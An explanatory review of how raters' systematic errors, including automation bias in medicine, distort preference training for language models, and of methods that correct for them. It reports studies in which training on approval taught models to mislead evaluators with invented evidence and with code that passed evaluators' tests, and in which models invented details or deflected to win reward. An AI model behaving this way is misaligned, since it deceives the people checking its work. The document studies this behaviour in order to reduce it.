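In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

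| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that were too severe.

These figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the simulated system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers did not compare the results with readings made without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may therefore have been hard to classify even without them.

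Even so, the results show why a single flip rate cannot describe these readers' errors. If inexperienced radiologists kept the accuracies in the table, they would misclassify 38% of mammograms when the AI was wrong 30% of the time, but 23% when it was wrong 5% of the time.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan both with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one normal structure as an aneurysm.

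Without AI, the three residents were certain that these structures were not aneurysms in 63% of readings. With the AI's false mark, they were certain in only 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The very experienced radiologists were certain in 63% of readings with or without the mark. But the AI also raised the share of real aneurysms that the residents caught from 69% to 100%. The differences between experience levels are uncertain because each level had only three readers.

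An AI that marks nothing can also mislead readers, because they may take the absence of marks as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Similarly, a rater could fail to notice that an AI answer leaves out a serious risk, if the answer seems so thorough that they don't look for omissions.

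### Does training protect doctors?

Wrong AI estimates of cancer risk misled early-stage radiology residents much more often than advanced residents in an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases.

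The advanced residents also had less confidence in the AI's wrong estimates, with a median rating of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents. They may have found the errors easier to spot than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did, because the reports described the findings in words and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points.

General training in AI offers less protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others,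 a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

About 70% of participants consulted the AI advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm without eliminating it.

Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from an AI or a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Hiding that an AI wrote an answer would therefore probably not stop raters from following it.

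### Training on approval: the experiment by Wen and colleagues

In the clinical studies, the AI's errors were already determined before anyone saw them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test directly whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder for people to catch.

The study used two tasks. In the first, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

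The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

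The first pair of columns below gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The second pair gives the share of all judgements that were wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | All judgements wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
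| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. On programming tasks, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier.

Training changed the models' mistakes. The untrained model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, and evaluators noticed. The trained model's arguments were consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's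 failed the evaluator's tests.

After training with the task-specific reward, only 41.5% of evaluators' judgements were correct, which is worse than chance. No correction for symmetric noise can fix an error rate above 50%. For example, if a developer set rDPO's flip rate to the 42.9% measured before training, the corrected share of correct judgements would be −10%, which is impossible.

### Was the training realistic?

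Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model had seen only the first few hundred words of each passage during training, and that the reward models had not seen the passage at all. The published version of their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), estimates that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

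The critics reran the version with the general reward, using a newer language model and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without providing the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

In a reply published with the critique, members of the original team argue that many developers shorten texts to save computation. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The dispute is therefore partly about how much evidence real raters look at, since a reward model given every passage may have more information than a rater with three minutes.

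The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues' measurements are still good evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but weak evidence about how large the effect would be in a well-run training process. The new accuracy figures don't settle that question, because 28% of the retrained model's answers were still wrong and nobody measured how many of those errors people would catch. Accuracy can rise while raters approve a larger share of the wrong answers, as in the invented example above.

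*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also supports the general mechanism. It reports that rewarding language models only for how far they shifted beliefs substantially increased misaligned behavior, including fabrication. Training on raters' preferences rewards persuasion less directly, so it may have a smaller effect. The researchers reduced the problem by telling the models which strategies to use, starting from a better model, and including the model's conduct in the reward.

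### When AI help reduces error

AI assistance has also reduced human error in clinical trials. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their workload was 44% lower. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI support and 40.4% without it.

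Results for open-ended diagnosis are less consistent. Sánchez also describes a trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently could not tell when GPT-4's advice was better than their own.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. When an AI marks a spot on an image, a doctor can look at that spot and decide, but checking a diagnosis can take as much work as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. It implies that a rater can quickly check an AI's claim that line 12 of a program divides by zero, but not its claim that the whole program is sound.

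### Judging before seeing the AI's view

One possible remedy is for people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents rated 112 mammography examinations without AI. Four weeks later, they saw their own ratings alongside the AI's output and could change them.

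When the readers reread the images with AI, they changed only 9.7% of their ratings. They correctly flagged 82.3% of the breasts that two experts judged suspicious, up from 72.0%, and cleared the others about as often as before. This is better than we would expect from the mammography experiment with simulated suggestions. But no comparison group reread the images without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

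*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning, Chen and collaborators) found little difference between clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first, who were 85% accurate, and those who gave their own opinion first, who were 82% accurate. Clinicians with only traditional resources were 75% accurate. However, giving their own opinion first should matter most when the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide that effect.

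Before reading an AI's answer, raters could write down their own answer or the facts that a good answer must contain. If the AI's answer is persuasive, they would then have something to check it against. This would take more time, and it would not help raters who know too little to write anything useful.

### Independent second raters

A second rater is less useful if the same AI output misleads both. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had pairs of radiologists read 758 mammograms, half from women with cancer. The second radiologist did not see the first's verdict, and two radiologists discussed any mammogram that either had flagged. They did this first without AI, then again six weeks later with both radiologists seeing the AI's output.

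Without AI, the readers caught 81% of cancers and correctly cleared 67% of healthy women. With AI, they caught 75% and cleared 86%, which brought them closer to the AI's own figures of 69% and 96%. Their total errors fell from 196 to 148, but they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found only 16 that they had missed without it. The AI shifted their shared threshold despite double reading and discussion.

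When several people rate the same AI answer, a persuasive mistake can mislead all of them. Suppose five evaluators vote independently, and each has the same probability of accepting any wrong answer, which Wen and colleagues measured under the task-specific reward as 41% before training and 65% after. Majority voting would lower the share of wrong answers accepted to 33% before training but raise it to 77% after.

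A developer could keep the second rater independent by withholding the AI's argument. In the question-answering task, the second rater would see only the passage, the question and the two possible answers. If the two raters disagreed, an expert could review the item. In long free-form answers, the claim is harder to separate from the argument for it.

### AI critiques of the answer

Developers can also have an AI system write a critique of an answer's flaws before a person rates it. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debate and automatically written tests among the proposed aids, but note that researchers had not evaluated most of these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

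A critique is also AI advice, so it can mislead raters too. Suppose raters judge 60% of answers correctly on their own, 80% with a correct critique and 20% with a wrong one, figures close to those for the inexperienced radiologists. If the critique is correct with probability a, their accuracy is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), which exceeds 60% only when a is above two-thirds. On subtle mistakes, a critic may be correct less often than that even if it does well on average, especially if it is a copy of the model that wrote the answer and has the same gaps in its knowledge.

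Longer explanations do not reliably prevent rater error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A critique should therefore work best when it names a specific flaw and gives the rater a quick way to confirm it, such as a test that the program fails or the sentence in a passage that contradicts the answer.

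### Measuring error again during training

Since the flip rate can change, developers need to measure it more than once. At intervals during training, they could collect answers from the current model, establish which are wrong, and count how many of the wrong answers ordinary raters approve. About 100 wrong answers per check would be enough to clearly detect a rise as large as the one Wen and colleagues found, from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise of five percentage points would take roughly 800 per check.

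Developers can also audit a model's answers and penalize the failures they find. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests such audits in training with reward models, comparing frequent small penalties with rare large ones while keeping the average penalty constant. Frequent mild audits improved answer quality, as rated by a judge, while rare severe ones hardly changed it. Without audits, models learned to produce whatever the reward model rewarded but could not verify. They invented specific details under one reward model and deflected under another.

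In these experiments, two general fixes, a length penalty and a combination of reward models from different families, each lowered quality below the level without audits. The experiments tested reward models, not human raters, but they suggest that developers with a limited budget for expert checks should spread the checks through training.

Raters may also change over time, particularly if they come to rely on AI help. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI in routine colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. Still, a developer who gives raters AI critiques should occasionally test them without the critiques to see whether they have become worse at catching mistakes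 themselves.

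## Estimating and correcting structured error

To correct structured error, a developer has to decide which part of a rater's choices reflects what the rater wants and which part is a mistake. The developer can't tell from the choices alone, because raters who want different things can produce the same dataset. Suppose a rater usually picks answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. The rater may want accurate answers but be misled by agreement, or may judge accuracy well and simply like answers that agree.

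### Why choices alone cannot reveal errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behavior alone does not rule out any goals. They described a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior.

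Some absurd explanations fit anyone's behavior perfectly: the person has no goals and acts from habit, is perfectly rational and wanted to do exactly what they did, or is perfectly irrational and wanted the opposite. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and the absurd ones were among the simplest. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it must include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If both the goals and the planner (the process that turns goals into actions) in a realistic explanation are reversed, the result still fits the behavior and the program is hardly any longer.

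The same reversal is possible with comparisons. In the earlier example of symmetric noise, the dataset records answer A 74% of the time because 80% of careful raters would choose it and the flip rate is 10%. It would record the same 74% if 20% would choose A and the flip rate were 90%. The standard methods exclude the second explanation by assuming that flip rates stay below one half, an assumption that fails for majority-wrong pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and do not come from the data.

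Paul Christiano similarly argued in a 2015 post that a system with a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation could imitate that person perfectly. To do better than the person, it would also need to know which actions were mistakes, and predicting behavior more accurately does not provide that information. He wrote that "The error model isn't an afterthought". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

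Both arguments assume that behavior is the only evidence. A biopsy or a drug reference book provides other evidence, and few people would dispute that a rater asked about accuracy should prefer the true answer. The problem is therefore easier to solve for factual errors than for questions of value, where a developer who "corrects" a choice may be overruling a preference.

### How accurate does a model of the rater have to be?

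No model of raters will be exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small mistake in such a model matters. They studied demonstrations, where a system infers a person's goal from how the person performs a task.

Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, a model can be as close as we like to a person's real behavior and still lead to an inferred reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves oddly on exactly the actions in the dataset, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

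Under a further condition, they proved a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and modeled behavior

Divergence here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The condition is that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward changes. Roughly, this means that if a person prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable never makes them switch.

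The Bradley-Terry model meets the condition as long as score differences stay within a fixed range. The limit therefore applies to the earlier invented example, in which 65% of raters choose the wrong answer when it agrees with a mistaken user. Correctness is worth 0.79 points, so a model that ignores the bias predicts that 69% of raters will choose correctly, when only 35% do. The divergence is 0.24. If score differences stay within one point, c is about 0.20 and the limit allows an error of up to 1.56 points. The actual error is 1.41 points, enough to rank the wrong answer above the correct one. The guarantee means that better models of raters lead to better rewards, but a bias the model omits can still do serious harm.

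Hong and colleagues also tested their result on simple navigation tasks and on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players land a spacecraft. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved their model from ideal play towards how people actually played.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measured the numerical distance between two rewards, which can be very small even when the rewards rank answers in opposite orders. For example, one reward might give answer A 0.01 and answer B 0, while another gives A 0 and B 0.01. Using a measure based on how rewards rank possible behaviors, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild mistakes in the model can cause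 very large errors in the reward.

A bias can even be useful if the developer models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. In one task, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their goal, so watching them revealed almost nothing about which of four goals they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their goal, and watching them removed about half the uncertainty. Similarly, a rater who always chose the better answer would reveal only the order of the answers, while a rater who chose with Bradley-Terry randomness would also reveal the size of the gaps between them.

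When Chan and colleagues modeled biased people as rational people who make random errors, the inferred rewards could be worse than a guess made before seeing any behavior. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. This supports giving a known cue its own term even if the developer can estimate its effect only roughly. However, the study used only simulated people, and none of them compared answers.

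### A flip rate for each comparison

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replaced the single flip rate of cDPO and rDPO with one that depends on the comparison. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), calculates the flip rate e by applying a logistic function to a weighted sum of the pair's features. It then trains the language model on the earlier noise formula, (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), where p is now the probability the model gives to the recorded choice.

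If the model is undecided, p is 50%, and with no flips training pushes it towards the recorded choice with a strength of 0.5. The push falls to 0.4 when e is 0.1 and to zero when e is 0.5. When e is 0.7, the push is −0.2, so training moves the model towards the answer the rater rejected. FA-DPO can therefore reverse a label, which cDPO and rDPO cannot do with a flip rate below one half.

The flip rates and the language model depend on each other, so Xu and colleagues train them in turn. They begin with a warm-up, in which the partly trained language model's predictions help set the flip rates. The warm-up relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorize mistakes. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it.

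In their main tests, they flipped labels according to a randomly chosen logistic function of each pair's features. The table gives accuracy as the share of unflipped test pairs that the model ranked correctly after training with 40% of labels flipped.

| Model and dataset | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
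| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

These are large improvements, but the test favors FA-DPO, because the researchers created the errors with the same kind of formula that the method fits. When they trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback without adding flips, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was about the same as DPO's (66.9% and 67.0%). AI systems supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so even that result is only weak evidence about human raters.

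The features limit which errors the method can represent. They are the average and the absolute difference of the two answers' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of the scores the model implies for them. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the answers swap places, because the order in a pair is arbitrary. As a result, the length features cannot show whether the rater chose the longer or shorter answer.

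In the earlier example with answer length, raters flip 5% of labels when the better answer is longer and 35% when it is shorter. If a pair has answers of 100 and 300 words, the average length is 200 and the difference is 200, whichever answer is better. A method that uses only these length features, as in Xu and colleagues' tests with added flips, must therefore assign the same flip rate in both cases. If it learns the overall average of 20%, it will, like rDPO, reward length even more than ordinary training does.

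The features based on the model's own scores may separate the two cases, because a model that has learned to favor length gives a smaller score gap when the better answer is shorter. But the gap is also small when the two answers really are close in quality. To represent a bias toward long answers directly, the flip rate needs a signed feature, such as the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's. This feature brings back the original problem, since raters may choose longer answers because those answers are better.

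### Less weight for choices that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to decide which choices to trust. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a well-known psychology test. People read that Linda is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

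The judge reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then calculates a weight:

weight = logistic(k × (θ − D))

The weight falls to one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.2 kept almost its full weight, while one with a D of 0.5 had a weight of about 0.05. The weight multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, which reduces the influence of choices that look biased.

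Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases, one with 205 questions and the other with about 29,000. They turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the answer a biased person would give. They simulated the raters instead of using people, by including one correctly labeled pair and a chosen number of wrongly labeled pairs for each question. After training a 7-billion-parameter language model, they measured how often it correctly answered new questions from the larger collection. The model had scored 42.4% before training.

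| Wrong labels for each correct label | Fixed weight | Weight from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On the smaller collection, with three wrong labels for each correct one, the score was about 10% with a fixed weight and 49.2% with the judge. Only 21 questions were available for that test.

The judge's weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can reduce the influence of a wrong label but cannot turn it into evidence for the other answer. The right answer could still score higher in these experiments because every question also had a correct label. For example, if three wrong labels each have a weight of 0.05 and one correct label has a weight of 1, the fitted scores favor the right answer by about 2.4 points. Without the correct label, the three wrong labels would still push the model towards the wrong answer, but more slowly.

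This matters because most preference datasets have only one label per pair. If 35% of raters choose correctly across a group of similar pairs, ignoring the other 65% can let the model learn the correct choice. If nearly all raters make the same mistake, the model has little left to learn from. A developer with a very accurate judge could do better by reversing the labels it rejects. Reversal is riskier, though, because when the judge rejects a correct label, reversing it creates a wrong label, while ignoring it only wastes a correct one.

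The method works only on biases that the judge recognizes. In the larger collection, the judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 types of bias, and on each of these the method improved on the fixed weight by more than 80 percentage points. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 checked examples of each bias to find types that the judge scored in the wrong direction, and inverted those scores, so even this method needed some reference labels.

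Another of their tests shows why the direction of an error matters. On the smaller collection, they calculated the weight from the question alone, ignoring the rater's answer. The trained model scored 9.4%, no better than with a fixed weight. When they calculated the weight only from the judge's view of the chosen answer, the model scored 54.6%. Knowing that a question is likely to mislead people does not help much unless the method can also tell which people were misled.

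### Expert reference labels

Expert reference labels provide the information that raters' choices lack. Experts judge a small set of items to a reference standard, and the developer counts how often ordinary raters were wrong. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the suspected kinds of error, such as favoring agreement or missing drug interactions, and sort the comparisons into groups accordingly. The groups should take into account which answer the rater chose.
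2. Draw a random sample from each group and have experts judge it without seeing the raters' choices.
3. Calculate each group's flip rate and its margin of error.
4. Leave groups with low flip rates alone, use the estimated rate to correct groups with moderate ones, and relabel or reverse groups in which most choices are wrong.

The most important thing to find out about a group is whether its flip rate is above 50%. If the true rate is 65%, a developer should collect at least 40 reference labels. The standard error is then √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or 7.5 percentage points, which puts 65% two standard errors above 50%. By chance, about half of such samples would still give an estimate below 65% and miss the two-standard-error mark. For an 80% chance of detecting the problem, the developer needs about 85 labels. Detecting a flip rate of 55% takes about 400 labels even at the two-standard-error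 minimum.

Sampling within groups saves a lot of expert time. If a suspected error affects a group that makes up 5% of comparisons, a developer who sampled from the whole dataset would need about 800 expert labels to get 40 from that group.

Developers can group choices only by features they can observe. In the invented example about agreement, most raters are wrong when the user is wrong, but the dataset doesn't record which users are wrong. The developer can see only whether the rater chose the answer that agrees with the user. Of the choices that agree, 24% are errors, and of those that disagree, 40% are. Both rates are below one half, so reversing every choice in either group would add more errors than it removed.

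Suppose the developer adds an AI fact-checker that is right about the user's belief 80% of the time. When it flags the belief as false and the rater chose the agreeing answer, the rater's choice is wrong 55% of the time. Reversing all of these choices would fix only slightly more labels than it broke. Having experts relabel these comparisons works much better, though they make up 28% of the dataset. The overall error rate falls from 26.5% to 10.9%, and the labels are correct 87% of the time when the user is wrong. The fitted weight on agreement drops from 1.41 points to 0.15.

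Developers can also use the trained model to find suspicious labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how changing the weight of one training label would affect a model's performance on a small trusted set. The researchers built one trusted set to detect a bias towards length and another to detect sycophancy. They took the 100 labels in Anthropic's preference data that were estimated to harm performance most and had people judge those pairs again, along with 100 random pairs. The judges, who included the researchers, did not see the original labels. The researchers concluded that biased labels are not uncommon in real data, but noted that people may interpret "helpful" differently, so some disagreements may not be errors.

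A small set of good labels can also guide an AI labeler. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used several language models to label new pairs after showing them similar pairs that people had already verified. This is cheaper than sending every pair to an expert, but the examples will not help the AI notice a kind of mistake that none of them covers.

### Combining a few expert labels with many ordinary ones

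A developer may only need to know how often something happens, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a small set of accurate measurements with many cheap predictions. They designed the method for predictions by machine-learning systems, but ordinary raters' judgements can take the place of the predictions:

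corrected average = average of all ordinary judgements − (ordinary average − expert average on the reference set)

Suppose ordinary raters call 23% of 10,000 answers harmful, and experts judge a random 200 of the 10,000. The raters call 44 of those 200 harmful (22%) and the experts call 36 harmful (18%), with ten false alarms and two misses by the raters. The raters' rate is 4 percentage points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 23 − 4, or 19%.

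The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the raters' errors / 200 + variance of the raters' judgements / 10,000)

This comes to 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points for the 200 expert labels alone. Reaching the same precision with expert labels alone would take nearly 480 labels. The method does not require the raters' errors to be random or independent, but the reference set must represent the whole population. A developer who sampled more heavily from suspicious groups would have to reweight the results.

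The gain disappears when raters are inaccurate. If they had made 28 false alarms and four misses on the 200 answers, the margin would be 5.4 points, slightly wider than with the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a parameter that gives the raters' judgements less weight when they are inaccurate.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. Their debiased DPO has many labels from an AI judge and a small number from people, which it treats as correct:

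debiased loss = loss on all AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels on the small set)

If the answers in the small set came from a different language model, a further weight adjusts for the difference. The same method would correct for structured rater error if ordinary raters' choices replaced the AI labels and experts' labels replaced the human labels. Apart from chance variation, the debiased loss equals the loss that experts' labels would have given on the whole dataset. It can therefore correct pairs that most raters get wrong, without sorting the comparisons into groups or estimating a flip rate.

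However, it needs enough reference labels to cover each kind of error. A random set of 200 pairs from the agreement example would include about 60 with a mistaken user, so the correction for those pairs would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The set would include only about four examples of an error that affects 2% of pairs. Wherever the two labels disagree, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap in favor of the trusted choice, so a flexible model could also memorize the reference set. Training therefore needs a limit, as it does with rDPO.

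Xia and colleagues report that their methods improved results on writing film reviews with a given sentiment, summarizing text, and answering questions in dialogue, and came close to the results of training on correct labels on all three. In some of these experiments, another AI model stood in for the human labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a similar correction on image generators and finds the largest gains where the artificial labels differed most from people's preferences. Both papers treat the human labels as the trusted ones, so neither tests what happens when people make the structured errors.

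### When the experts are wrong

All these corrections treat experts as right, but experts often disagree, as the breast biopsy panel and the HealthBench physicians did.

The effect of expert mistakes on an estimated flip rate depends on whether experts make the same mistakes as raters. If their mistakes are independent of the raters', they pull the estimate towards 50%. For example, if experts are wrong on 10% of pairs, a true flip rate of 65% would appear as 62%, which hardly matters. But a true flip rate of 5% would appear as 14%, so a developer might try to correct a group of comparisons that was already nearly perfect.

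Mistakes that experts share with raters lower the estimated flip rate. If experts were wrong on 10% of pairs, and raters were also wrong on all of those, a flip rate of 65% would appear as 55%, and the developer would need about ten times as many labels to show that it was above one half. If most experts held the same misconception as the raters, the raters' labels would look accurate and the developer would not investigate. Another expert with the same training may not reveal the problem, so the reference standard should use different evidence where possible, such as running a program or checking what happened to a patient.

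Some developers keep only the items on which experts are confident. For its knowledge and mathematics questions, *Multimodal RewardBench* kept an example only if experts judged the supposedly correct answer to be fully correct. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes contested items. If raters make most of their mistakes on those items, a flip rate estimated from the remaining items will be too low.

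### Could a capable model learn past its raters' mistakes?

Correction may be unnecessary if a capable model can infer what its raters were trying to reward. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), which Horter and colleagues cite, found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperformed the weaker model. A strong model may already be able to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the labels may only need to train it to give the correct ones. It could then learn to do so despite labeling mistakes that don't fit that pattern.

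That is plausible for random mistakes, but a model can learn to predict structured ones. In the agreement example, predicting that raters will always pick the correct answer is right for 73.5% of their choices, while predicting that they will always pick the agreeing answer is right for 82.5%. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it favors learning the bias, and a more capable model is better able to learn it.

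The experiments with structured errors mostly count against relying on a model's capability to overcome them. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, training with a fixed weight and three wrong labels for each correct one lowered the model's score from 42.4% to 1.8%. The researchers also hoped that weak-to-strong generalization would make up for a poor judge, but the model hardly improved on the biases that the judge could not recognize.

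Xu and colleagues' results give the objection some support. With 40% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO reached 65.0% accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model and only 51.9% with the 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model would probably have been more accurate with clean labels too, so it is unclear how much less the errors affected it. These models are also much smaller than the best current systems, which have learned far more before preference training begins.

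But a model that can identify the right answer may still learn to give the one that raters prefer. In the smaller of Horter and colleagues' collections, ChatGPT 5.2 could tell the biased answer from the correct one in 98% of pairs. This ability helped because the researchers used it to reweight the labels. A developer can test whether a model learns the raters' bias by training it on ordinary raters' choices and checking whether its choices match the raters' or the experts' on reference pairs where the two disagree.

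### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in what outside information they use and in whether they can overturn a wrong majority.

| Method | What it assumes | What the developer needs | What researchers have tested it on | Can it correct a majority-wrong pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO and rDPO | One flip rate below one half, whatever the content | An estimate of the flip rate | Random flips and ordinary human preferences | No |
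| Penalty or separate term for a cue | The cue is known, and its effect is separable from quality | A detector for the cue and a measure of quality | Choosing among several answers by adjusted score | Yes, if that cue caused the error |
| Reliability learned from agreement | Raters err independently | Records of who rated what, often with several labels per item | Human preferences, crowd workers' labels and simulated raters | Sometimes, if one rater is highly reliable |
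| FA-DPO | Features of the pair predict flips, and early training is mostly right | Features that match the real errors | Flips simulated from similar features | Yes, if its estimated flip rate is above one half |
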